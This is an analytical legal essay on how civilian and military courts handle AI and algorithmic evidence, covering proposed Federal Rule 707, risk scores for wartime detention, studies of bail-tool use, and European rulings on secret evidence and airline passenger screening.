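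Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on software. In one patent case, a federal court in Delaware applied the rule to exclude a damages expert's opinion, partly because he could not explain how a commercial tool had calculated its scores. The difficulty arises when nobody testifies as an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Jesse Furman is a federal judge and chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the evidence rules of the civilian federal courts.

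In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

Without an expert, judges tend to rely instead on authentication, the test of whether an item is what the party offering it says it is. Two civilian rulings from 2025, both discussed in a memorandum to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), show how much the results of this approach can differ.

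In *United States v. Gafford*, a woman whose mail was going missing mailed an Apple AirTag, a tracking device, to her brother, and it arrived. She then mailed one to herself and tracked it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but the appeals court accepted the evidence. Her trial run was a reasonable check because she knew where the first parcel should end up. A soldier who runs a recording through a voice-matching program cannot check the result this way, since he doesn't know whose voice it is.

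*United States v. Gogic* is closer to a military case. Prosecutors in a drug-trafficking trial offered messages that European police took from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone network. The defence said that officers had used several programs, and probably AI, to decrypt and organise the messages, and that somebody had modified the files more than once. The prosecution had a certificate stating that the files were copies from a European storage medium. It disclaimed any technical knowledge of how the police had captured or decrypted the data. The judge held that the certificate did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable, and excluded the messages unless prosecutors could show more. A military prosecutor relying on an ally's intelligence could easily be in the same position.

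The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, agreed with the concern in *Gogic* but thought authentication was a poor way to address it. Courts normally apply a low standard of proof when authenticating evidence, and authentic output can still be wrong.

### The proposed Federal Rule 707

The committee responded by proposing a new Federal Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four reliability requirements if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The rule would exempt "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers.

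The committee received 59 comments on the rule. Three supported it without qualification, 27 supported it subject to changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" would cover emails and dashcam videos, although the rule applied only to output equivalent to an expert opinion. Others feared the rule would help parties introduce AI conclusions without an expert. Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested the rule, replied that parties could already do that and that the rule would add a hurdle.

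The Justice Department opposed the proposed rule as premature, saying there had been only a "handful" of real cases. It also warned that prosecutors might have to call two experts, one to vouch for the software and another to interpret the result. The department has a point about cost, but its prosecutors would be among those who had to meet the new requirement. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that the problem already exists in criminal trials, where police officers who don't know how a tool works testify that they used it as they were trained to. The ACLU wanted the rule to require an expert in every case, partly because a tool's documentation often comes from the company selling it.

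The New York City Bar Association suggested limiting the rule to machines that draw inferences, excluding those that measure. Applied to intelligence, the limited rule would cover a program's conclusion about who was carrying a phone, but not the phone's recorded position. The distinction is useful, though some outputs fall in between, such as a location that software estimated from weak signals.

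In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. The new version covered "artificial intelligence", required notice to the other side, and ordinarily required an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under the accompanying note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether tests resembled the case at hand, whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, what records it keeps, and whether anybody can reproduce or audit the output.

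Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering it has not proved the method reliable. An expert can overcome this by explaining how the developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it seldom errs. Legal scholars disagree about whether test results should be enough. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that judges must be able to follow the method, and that *Daubert* forbids accepting a result otherwise. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept good independent testing in place of an explanation, but they add that generative AI had not yet had such testing for courtroom use. The committee's compromise seems sensible, since *Daubert* treats error rates as evidence of reliability, but it depends on tests that somebody outside the agency can examine.

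Bellin would instead apply the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what somebody else told them, to AI statements. According to Furman's report, the rule is a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which an AI process cannot undergo. Bellin's proposal would also have less effect in a military commission, where the judge can admit some hearsay that a civilian court would exclude.

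The committee did not send the revised draft out for another round of comment. In June 2026 the standing committee above it decided not to act for the time being, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's commentary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask whether it needed a rule at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

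### Whether the rule would reach military courts

Even if the civilian courts adopted Rule 707, it might not apply in a court-martial. Under Military Rule 1102, most amendments to the federal rules automatically amend the "parallel provisions" of the military rules after 18 months, unless the president decides otherwise. The new rule has no obvious parallel, and the existing Military Rule 707 bans polygraph evidence. A military judge could reasonably conclude that a federal rule on AI neither replaces the polygraph ban nor creates a new military rule by itself. The president could resolve this by adopting the text under another number.

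The federal rules can also apply in courts-martial through Military Rule 101, which requires courts to follow them, and the cases interpreting them, where the military rules give no guidance. A defence lawyer could argue that the military rules give none on AI conclusions with no expert behind them. The prosecution would answer that Military Rules 702 and 901 already cover expert evidence and authentication. Commissions have separate evidence rules, which the defence secretary issues, so a change to the court-martial rules would not necessarily affect them.

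A simpler policy is to exclude a doubtful technology altogether, as the polygraph ban does. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), partly because scientists disagreed about whether polygraphs work. But in that case the ban kept the accused, an airman who had passed a polygraph test, from using the result. A ban on AI conclusions could likewise stop a defendant from using a program's output to show that someone else made a call.

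For now, a military judge who wants to examine a program can use Rule 702 if an expert testifies, or the rules on authentication and general fairness if none does. The judge could also ask the draft note's questions, which are sensible but have no legal force.

### A voice match reduced to one sentence

Suppose an army sergeant is on trial for telling a militia when a convoy would leave. An intelligence agency has a 40-second recording of the call. Its classified program compared the caller's voice with 20,000 stored voices, and 21 scored above its threshold for a match, with the sergeant's ranked fourth. In the agency's tests on similar recordings, the program wrongly matched two different speakers once in every thousand comparisons.

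At that rate, a search of 20,000 voices should produce about 20 false matches. At most one of the 21 people can be the caller, and three of them matched better than the sergeant. The result could still be strong evidence when combined with other evidence. For example, if the sergeant was the only one of the 21 who knew the departure time, the case against him would be serious.

The prosecution offers the court a substitute: "Technical analysis identified the speaker as the accused." The judge, who has read the agency's file, should reject it because the sergeant could respond only by denying that the voice is his. If the defence had the full results, it could name three better matches and ask where those people were.

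A longer summary could give the number of voices searched, the number of matches, where the sergeant ranked among them and the tested error rate, without revealing how the agency intercepted the call. Even this may not be enough for some defences. If the sergeant says his cousin made the call, his lawyers will need the recording so that an expert can compare the two voices.

| What someone might check | Judge | Defence with the single sentence | Defence with the longer summary | Appeal court |
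|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the caller said | Can hear the recording, with an interpreter | Nothing | Nothing, unless it also gets the recording | Can hear the recording if it is in the sealed record |
| How many people matched | Can read the search results if the agency supplies them | Nothing | Can argue that others matched better | Can read the results if they are in the sealed record |
| How often the program errs | Can read the agency's tests, but privately hears only the prosecution's account of them | Nothing | Can challenge the figure, but cannot rerun the tests | Can reread the same tests |
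| Why the program ranked the sergeant fourth | Perhaps nothing, if even its engineers cannot say | Nothing | Perhaps nothing | Perhaps nothing |

The agency might object that publishing an error rate would help its enemies disguise their voices. It would then have to choose between accepting the longer summary and risking a sanction. As a sanction, the judge could exclude the match or rule against the government on who was speaking. Dismissing the charges would be hard to justify if the other evidence was strong.

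In a commission, the prosecution could also rely on the Military Commissions Act, which lets it conceal the sources and methods by which the government acquired evidence if the judge finds the evidence reliable and the concealment consistent with a fair trial. This provision plainly covers the wiretap. It less clearly covers a program that analysed the recording afterwards, and the judge would have to assess the program's reliability either way. According to Counsel Stack, the Act also lets the judge admit a recording with its classified parts removed, unless fairness requires the whole. The shortened recording might be long enough for the panel to hear the voice but too short for a defence expert to test it.

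Brian MacKenzie, a retired judge, argues in *AI Evidence and Due Process* (2026) that defendants should be given independent test results, error rates for people like them, the conditions the system was designed for, and the name of a qualified person who reviewed the output. He considers source code the wrong thing to ask for. The longer summary supplies little of what he recommends, since the only tests are the agency's own. The sergeant might have an unusual accent, or the program might have learned to recognise a type of handset as well as a voice. The evidence committee's papers describe a similar failure, in which an image system learned to identify horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. A low average error rate would not reveal a reliance on handsets unless the tests had included different ones.

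The prosecution could also leave the match out of the trial, so that the panel heard no algorithmic conclusion. It might instead call a colleague who says he recognises the sergeant's voice. A witness who knows a voice may ordinarily identify it without being an expert. But if an investigator had told the colleague about the match before playing the recording, the defence would need to know that in order to challenge the identification. Rule 505 lets the judge grant access to classified material that helps to rebut the prosecution's case, so the defence lawyers could ask for the match even though nobody had offered it as evidence, but only if they suspected that it existed.

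## Risk scores for wartime detention: the proposals and the evidence from civilian courts

An internment review has to predict what a detainee would do if released, unlike a court-martial, which decides what somebody has already done. American civilian courts already use software to make similar predictions for bail, sentencing and parole. Deeks argued in *Predicting Enemies* (2018) that armies would soon want such tools too. She found no evidence that the American military was studying the courts' software, though she thought it might already have something comparable. The debate that followed therefore concerns a proposal, and the evidence on how judges use scores comes from civilian courts.

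### Why an army might want a score

Deeks points out that a bail judge and an internment reviewer face much the same question, and that an army may have to ask it about many people. The United States detained at least 150,000 people in Iraq and Afghanistan. An army knows little about its detainees early in a war, but it later learns about their tribes, neighbourhoods and travel routes, and about what people did after their release. Deeks thinks that if American forces had recorded such information accurately in Iraq between 2003 and 2009, a score based on it might have helped them decide whom to keep detained. This kind of score would rate people already in custody, whereas the West Bank system picked out people to investigate.

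She wants armies to learn from the courts' difficulties first, starting with bad data. Soldiers who collected information on roadside bombs in Iraq were more concerned with surviving them than with recording details, and a bomb that exploded left less to examine than one that failed. The army therefore had its best records on the least effective bombs. Programmers also have to choose what the score predicts. If the law allows internment only for imperative reasons of security, a program that predicts any threat, however slight, doesn't measure what the reviewer has to decide.

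Deeks recommends that armies test a program repeatedly and treat its score as only one item of intelligence. She also suggests telling officers that they may disregard a prediction whose basis they cannot explain. This advice would let a military judge disregard almost any score from an opaque model.

She wants to avoid a "double black box", an opaque program inside military operations that are already secret. She proposes that the military publicly explain why it uses predictive software, which laws apply, how it tests its data and how it trains staff not to trust the output too much. It would withhold the detailed data, the individual predictions and probably the program's contents. Her model is the speeches and reports in which the Bush and Obama administrations eventually set out their legal grounds for fighting al-Qaeda, after years of secrecy had damaged relations with allies.

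Deeks expects this openness to bring in outside expertise, reassure allies and earn more deference from courts. The extra deference would help the army more than the detainee, because a published policy does not show that the score in his file is right. She accepts that outsiders might be unable to check whether the military had avoided biased data. Under her proposal, a judge would at least know that scores exist and what rules govern them, but would still need the inputs and error rate for the case at hand.

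### The debate on the Red Cross blog

In 2019 the ICRC's law and policy blog published a series of replies and additions to Deeks's article. Lorna McGregor, who works on human rights and technology, argued that adopting an algorithm changes how an institution decides, even if a person has the last word, because it can displace older ways of gathering evidence. On this argument, armies should settle the rules before they introduce the software. McGregor also objected that a score describes how a group of similar people behave, whereas both human rights law and the law of armed conflict require a decision about the individual. On this view, software alone could not lawfully decide a detention, and a human reviewer helps only if that person understands the score and does not simply defer to it.

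Deeks had heard the objection about groups from a judge, who told her that he considered only the characteristics of the person in front of him. In her post *Detaining by algorithm*, she replied that many judges surely draw on their memory of similar defendants, and so use unwritten algorithms. She added that if testing showed that software predicted better, its advice might be worth having, and would sometimes be to release. An official could still weigh facts the software lacked, such as remorse. Her reply is convincing against the idea that statistics have no place in the decision. It is less convincing on the requirement of an individual assessment when the reviewer has only the score, because the reviewer then has no other facts about the detainee to weigh against it.

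Deeks expected soldiers to trust risk scores more than judges do, because soldiers work under greater time pressure and are more comfortable with technology. Someone argued to McGregor that soldiers are instead used to risk and would be more willing to release a person against the software's advice. McGregor answered that such decisions would remain risky, and that a military judge might be "unable to understand the intelligence base" behind the software's conclusion. This could mean that the judge cannot see the sources or cannot follow the model, and the two problems have different remedies. McGregor recommended monitoring and testing for the problem, which seems right because neither side had data on internment reviewers.

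Tess Bridgeman, a national security lawyer, doubted that an army could build a usable model. It would need a large amount of reliable data, and people on the other side of a war have little reason to provide it. It would also need to know whether it had been right to detain the people already in its records. Bridgeman asked whether the result would be more accurate, cheaper or faster than existing reviews. Software has become much easier to build since 2019, which weakens the objection about cost, but this doesn't help if the necessary facts were never recorded.

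### A tool built for one population and used on another

One danger is that a program that works in one society can give misleading results in another because the same fact means something different there. Computer scientists call this the "portability trap". Deeks gives the example of owning a weapon, which is weak evidence about a man in Afghanistan or Yemen, where many men carry one.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 2 per cent of men are dangerous in both a city and a rural province. In the city, 40 per cent of dangerous men and 5 per cent of harmless men own a rifle, so knowing that a man owns one raises the chance that he is dangerous from 2 to 14 per cent. In the province, 90 per cent of dangerous men and 80 per cent of harmless men own a rifle, so the chance rises only from 2 to 2.2 per cent. A model trained in the city would give every rifle owner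 in the province a risk about six times too high.

The same thing can happen within one country as a war changes. Bridgeman notes that alliances shift, so an old warning sign may point to the wrong people. In Iraq the United States was fighting both al-Qaeda and Shia militias, and Deeks thinks the two might have needed separate models. She also recalls a missile-defence program that the American military wrote for the upper atmosphere, where treating any target as hostile was reasonable. The military later used the program at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, and shot down two.

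Hackett and Comninos add that a tool can also be unsuited to the applicable law. Software designed for a high-security prison would suit a prisoner-of-war camp badly, because prisoners of war must be able to move around the camp freely. They want a fresh legal review whenever an army uses a tool for a new purpose or in a new kind of conflict. They also suggest "shadow testing", in which the software rates real cases but nobody uses the ratings to make decisions. This would show how the software rates local people without putting anyone's liberty at risk, but it could not show whether the ratings were right about the people the army kept detained.

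### What nobody learns about people who stay in detention

Suppose an army reviews 1,000 detainees and releases 600, of whom 30 later attack someone. The other 400 remain in custody, so no one can observe how many of them would have done the same. The total number of dangerous detainees could be anywhere from 30 to 430. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A model trained on the 600 has data only on people whom reviewers considered safe enough to release. If the programmers label the other 400 as threats, the model learns to imitate the reviewers, including their mistakes.

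Criminal courts have the same problem with people they jail, but they start with better records. Deeks notes in her post that a conviction follows substantial evidence, whereas nobody is likely to test an army's label of "threat" as rigorously. Detention can also change people. According to news reports cited in *Predicting Enemies*, many men who joined Islamic State had spent time in American custody in Iraq, and some became radicals there. An attack by such a man after his release would not prove that he was dangerous when soldiers captured him.

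*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and risk scores and describes a partial way around the problem. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in New York City, where chance determined which judge heard a case and some judges were stricter than others. The people released by lenient judges gave some idea of how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. For defendants jailed even by lenient judges, the researchers had to try different assumptions. In their simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime, mostly failures to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime.

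An army could copy the method by assigning files to review boards at random and recording what released detainees did. But the New York model was trained on data from more than 500,000 defendants in one city at peace, and failing to appear in court is far easier to record than joining an ambush.

### Loomis and the trade-secret score

American courts have already had to decide whether a judge may use a score whose workings are secret. The best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included results from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the assessment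 when refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

The company that made COMPAS would not disclose how it weighed the inputs. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The justices disagreed, partly because he had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, such as how often police had arrested him, and he could correct any that were wrong. They contrasted this with an older case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw.

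That reasoning gives little support to a score based on secret intelligence. Loomis could check the inputs but not the weights, whereas the man in the invented wedding case could check neither and would not have known that his brother's phone call had been used. A government lawyer who cited *Loomis* in an internment case would have to explain why the court considered it important that the defendant could see the answers.

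The ruling also limits what a judge may do with a score. It may not decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. It may help to show whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it cannot settle even that, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry five written warnings:

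- The company has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares people with a national sample, nobody has completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant updating.
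- The makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

The ban on using a score to imprison somebody would not necessarily extend to internment. The justices explained that sentencing also serves to punish and deter, and a prediction of future crime does not help with either. Internment is supposed to be purely preventive, so a prediction fits its purpose better. The requirement for independent reasons would help a detainee more, but a reviewer could easily appear to meet it without doing so. For example, the reviewer might cite the score and one of its inputs as separate grounds, as the analyst did in the wedding case.

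The warnings are sensible, but they give a judge no way to know how far to adjust a score, or even in which direction. A defence expert testified that courts did not know whether COMPAS was comparing defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The justices said they could not evaluate the conflicting studies of its accuracy. They upheld the sentence after finding that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight", and the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without it. The ruling therefore did not address a case in which the score changed the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017, although, as Deeks records, the federal government had conceded that the lack of transparency could raise serious issues.

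### What judges do when they receive a score

The tools predict moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of six bail tools found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to offend or miss court than to a randomly chosen person who did neither. Guessing would give 0.5. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

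It is harder to establish whether scores improve judges' decisions. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Judges decided whether an arrested person could go free on a signed promise to return or had to deposit cash first. In a random half of 1,891 cases, they saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores calculated from age and criminal history.

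| What the judge did | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

According to the trial's own analysis, judges agreed with the recommendation 70 per cent of the time when they had not seen it, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report this as the rate for judges who had. Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in eighteen. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence either that a judge relies on a score or that the judge has checked it.

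The trial also gets around the selective labels problem. Suppose the invented army shows a score to reviewers in a second, randomly chosen group of 1,000 cases. Without the score, reviewers released 570 people who stayed peaceful and 30 who attacked someone. With it, they release 595 who stay peaceful and 25 who attack. Because the groups were chosen at random, both began with about the same number of harmless people, so the reviewers with the score must be holding about 25 fewer of them, and they have also released five fewer attackers. The score has therefore prevented about 30 mistakes, even though nobody knows how many harmless people are still detained in either group.

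Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison for Dane County and found that judges made about as many mistakes with the recommendation as without it, with no significant improvement. Following it in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges, mainly because it would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used the way courts assign cases to compare bail judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, but that was only about six judges, since the study covered 62 according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

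The researchers also collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use. The successful judges seemed to use them well, and were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well.

These two studies do not show whether judges or software predict better in general, because they concern different judges and the comparison depends on how harsh a particular tool's recommendations are and which mistakes the researchers count. In a third study, of sentencing in Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence declined over time. Judges tended to be more lenient than advised towards some defendants because of factors such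 as age or employment, but Black defendants received longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had modest effects at most and see no sign so far that judges rely on them too much.

Their review describes no experiments on whether explaining a score, or attaching a written warning like Wisconsin's, changes how much judges rely on it. Courts and armies that require either are making a reasonable guess about its effect.

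### A judge who cannot see the inputs

The finding about poor overrides could well apply to military judges, since officers have no obvious advantage over bail judges in knowing when to distrust a score. They might do worse, because the successful bail judges appear to have used facts in the file that the software had missed, and a military judge with only a score and a one-paragraph summary has few such facts. An override would then be close to a guess. Following the score may also be unsafe, because a wartime score might be much less accurate than a bail tool, and perhaps nobody has measured its error rate.

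The small effect in Dane County is less likely to carry over to military detention. The score there added little because it summarised a criminal record that a judge could consider anyway. For a military judge who cannot see the sources, a number may be the most definite thing in the file. Disagreeing with it could also be harder. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) propose a model in which people treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it, as when a judge hesitates to overrule a high-risk assessment. A bail judge who releases the wrong person usually risks a missed hearing or another offence, whereas a military judge risks an attack on the judge's own side. The lack of over-reliance among civilian judges is therefore weak reassurance, especially as none of the studies in the review tested military reviewers.

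The trial's design would be more useful to an army than its results. An army whose reviewers now see only scores and summaries could give them the underlying intelligence in a randomly chosen half of cases, then record what the released detainees did. If reviewers made fewer mistakes with the intelligence, the difference would measure how much secrecy was harming the army's decisions. The test would need many releases and a reliable way to track people through a war, and Bridgeman's doubts about wartime data apply here too.

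## European courts: summaries for the accused and a ban on self-learning screening

European civilian courts have ruled on secret sources and on opaque models, but never on both in a single military case. The European Court of Human Rights and Britain's House of Lords decided how much of a secret case the state must reveal to the person it detains or restricts. The EU's Court of Justice decided what an authority must see before it acts on a security agency's opinion. It also decided what kind of software may single out airline passengers, in the only one of these cases that concerned software.

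### What the state must tell a detainee

After the September 2001 attacks, Britain began detaining foreigners it suspected of international terrorism but could not deport because they risked ill-treatment abroad. They could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), an independent civilian court. Its judges read all the evidence, while the detainee and his lawyers saw only the "open" part. A security-cleared special advocate read the "closed" part and argued for him in the closed hearing.

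Nine of these men complained that they could not answer a case they had not seen. The European Court of Human Rights gave the leading ruling on such complaints in February 2009, in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The judges accepted that Britain faced an emergency and had good reason to protect its sources. But because the men had faced long and apparently indefinite detention, the court held that they were entitled to substantially the same guarantees as a criminal defendant. A special advocate could partly make up for the secrecy, but could not do so "in any useful way" unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions.

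An allegation can be specific without revealing its source. The judges gave the example of a claim that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could offer an alibi or an innocent explanation for being there without learning who had reported him. But a hearing would be unfair if the open material consisted of general assertions and the decision rested "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material. The court applied this rule to each man separately.

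| Detainees | What the state disclosed | What it kept secret | Could they challenge the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five men | Details such as purchases of particular equipment, and meetings with named suspects on stated dates | Other evidence | Yes |
| Two men | Large sums passing through one man's bank account, and the other's fund-raising by fraud | The evidence linking the money to terrorism | No |
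| Two men | Membership of named extremist groups | Most of the evidence that SIAC relied on | No |

The two men accused of raising money knew a good deal about the case against them, but not the fact that made the money incriminating. Someone whom an army told which numbers he had phoned, but not why those numbers mattered, would be in much the same position.

### Why strong secret evidence is not enough

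Britain released the men in March 2005 and immediately placed them under control orders, restrictions that could come close to house arrest. Later in 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the European ruling to three other men under control orders in *AF (No 3)*. The government argued that a hearing could be fair without disclosure if the closed evidence was so strong that disclosure would make no difference.

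The Lords rejected this argument. Lord Phillips held that the person must have enough information to give effective instructions, "however cogent" the closed case may be. Lord Hope called this an irreducible minimum and said that a judge must quash the order if the government cannot meet it. Another judge had earlier described the requirement as telling the person the gist of the grounds for suspicion. None of the three men had received enough information, so the Lords sent all the cases back.

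Phillips did not think the old approach had carried much risk of wrong results. A control order required only reasonable suspicion, and he expected closed evidence would sometimes put that suspicion beyond doubt. But officials could also become suspicious by misreading facts that the person could innocently explain, and he did not want to rely on judges to tell the two situations apart. He also thought that if a court imposed restrictions without explaining them, the people affected would resent it and the public would distrust it.

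Lord Hoffmann agreed with the outcome only because the European ruling bound Britain internationally. He thought the ruling was wrong and might destroy the control order system. In his view, evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is irrefutable, and a system that freed a thousand guilty men to avoid convicting one innocent man might not protect the public.

Hoffmann had a fair point that the state may have to release someone dangerous to protect a source. But he gave no figures for how often detainees could answer seemingly conclusive evidence, and his argument assumes that an experienced judge can recognise strong evidence. A judge is less likely to manage this when software has produced part of the evidence. The findings in the invented wedding case might look conclusive to a judge, although they all depended on one wrong name. The phone's owner could undermine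 them by saying that his brother made the call.

Neither ruling discusses algorithms, but telling a man that his risk score is 0.87 would almost certainly count as a general assertion. To satisfy the rule, the state would have to disclose underlying facts, such as that someone used his phone on a stated date to arrange the transport of equipment. This is harder with an opaque model, because nobody can be sure that the gist includes the facts that raised the score. The man might explain the call convincingly and still be detained because the score depended mainly on something else.

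British courts require a gist in closed cases only where a person's liberty is at risk or the Convention's right to a fair hearing applies, according to The Justice Gap's *In the dark*. In 2020 the High Court ruled that neither condition was met when the human rights group Reprieve and two MPs challenged the government's refusal to hold a public inquiry into British involvement in torture. *In the dark* also criticises the government for often supplying only "headline allegations" even when it owes a gist. The excluded person can hardly tell whether the government could have disclosed more.

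### What special advocates can and cannot do

A special advocate first meets the excluded person, who has seen only the open case, to take instructions. After reading the closed material, the advocate may not contact the person or the person's own lawyers without the court's permission. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others*, a 2009 Court of Appeal practice note by Sir Anthony Clarke, lists the advocate's remaining tasks, which include asking for more documents or a gist, negotiating with the government's lawyers and testing the evidence before the court.

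In *AF (No 3)*, the special advocates told the Lords that they agreed with another judge's account of their limits. They can usually question whether evidence is reliable and consistent, how much it proves and whether it has an obvious innocent meaning, but they cannot supply an explanation that only the excluded person knows. With an algorithmic conclusion, an advocate could ask for the error rate or notice that an analyst had counted the same phone call twice, although the advocate might need a technical expert's help with the statistics. But the advocate would not know about the brother without instructions from the excluded person.

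States can choose whether to ban contact. *A. and Others* describes a former Canadian procedure in which lawyers for a security review committee could keep talking to the person after reading all the secret evidence. Such contact is risky because even a careful question about a wedding could reveal that someone had recorded a call. Still, nine of Britain's thirteen special advocates told a parliamentary committee that the ban caused them serious difficulties.

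On 15 April 2024, twenty-five special advocates, including sixteen King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the attorney general they would accept no new appointments. The barrister Angus McCullough (2024) described them as a substantial majority of special advocates and blamed the government's continuing failure to support the system properly. The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg pointed to a recent High Court order that opened the way for special advocates in the case of a former civil servant suspected of leaking secrets. The order might achieve nothing if no advocate could be found. The European ruling would be of little use to someone without an advocate, since it assumes there is one to instruct.

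### The special advocate and the probing judge

Israel relies on judges to test secret evidence. In *Secret Evidence and the Due Process of Terrorist Detentions*, Barak-Erez and Waxman (2009) compare this "judicial management" with the British and Canadian use of special advocates. They conclude that how well each model works depends on the institutions of the country's courts, which is a reason to be wary of copying either. A probing judge needs time, access to intelligence officers and enough independence to disbelieve them. The retired Israeli justices whom Krebs interviewed doubted that they could test the evidence alone.

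One possible advantage of the Israeli model is that a judge who has read the file can still question the detainee, whereas a British special advocate who has read it normally cannot. But the judge has to both look for weaknesses in the state's case and decide it, and nobody else in the closed hearing has the job of challenging the state. A gist would help under both models, because the detainee's explanation has to come from the detainee.

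Israel could combine special defence counsel with summaries for the detainee. In *Legal expert proposes state-named lawyer review secret evidence in administrative detention cases*, Bob reports that the criminal law scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer urged a parliamentary committee to let a special defence counsel read the classified file. Bob called this a revolutionary change. The counsel could challenge the state's case before the judge, but Britain's experience suggests that counsel would achieve much less if the detainee knew only that he was alleged to be a threat.

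### When the deciding authority sees only an opinion

In September 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a case, *GM*, in which the decision-maker had not seen the evidence either. A Hungarian court had granted a man refugee status in 2012. According to the Court's *Press Release No 161/22* (2022), Hungary's immigration authority withdrew that status in 2019 because of an unexplained opinion from two security agencies. KISA (2021), which compared Hungary, Poland and Cyprus, reported that the Hungarian authority had no access to the classified data and had to follow such opinions.

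The EU court ruled that national law may not impose this arrangement. The authority deciding on refugee status must have "all the relevant information". It must assess and weigh the facts itself and give full reasons. Security agencies may supply some of the information, and some of it may stay confidential. But the law cannot require the authority to rely on an unreasoned opinion without seeing the facts behind it.

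This goes further than *Parhat*, which let the American government use alternatives to the raw intelligence if the tribunal could still assess its reliability. It would also rule out an asylum procedure in which officials had to reject everyone whose security score exceeded a threshold. If the authority could see all the inputs but nobody could explain the score, the authority could still assess the inputs itself, but it would have to base its reasons on them. Officials may also fail to examine material they can access. According to KISA, the Cypriot authorities could read the classified data but did not always examine all of it.

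Under *GM*, the person affected or their adviser must also learn at least the substance of the grounds, although a state may withhold evidence that would endanger someone or reveal secret methods. Hungary argued that it was enough for the reviewing court to read the file. The EU court disagreed, because the right of defence exists so that the person can comment on the evidence, which a well-informed judge cannot do for them. This reasoning also counts against relying solely on a judge to probe the evidence. EU law does not require a special advocate, and states can choose another procedure that achieves the same result.

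### Screening airline passengers

Three months before *GM*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Ligue des droits humains* on software that flags air passengers for a security check. A Belgian human rights group had challenged rules that require airlines to send booking records, including itineraries, contact details, baggage and methods of payment, to a unit in each EU country. Under the EU directive at issue, software compares every passenger's record with databases and with "pre-determined criteria". An article on the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the European Commission's explanation that the criteria are meant to find criminals and terrorists whom the police do not yet know.

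In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the software's matches for at least five out of six of the people it had identified. That figure includes both matches with the criteria and matches with databases. A false database match may only mean that two people share a name, which a reviewer can often resolve by checking a date of birth. Rejecting a match with the criteria requires some understanding of why the person seemed suspicious.

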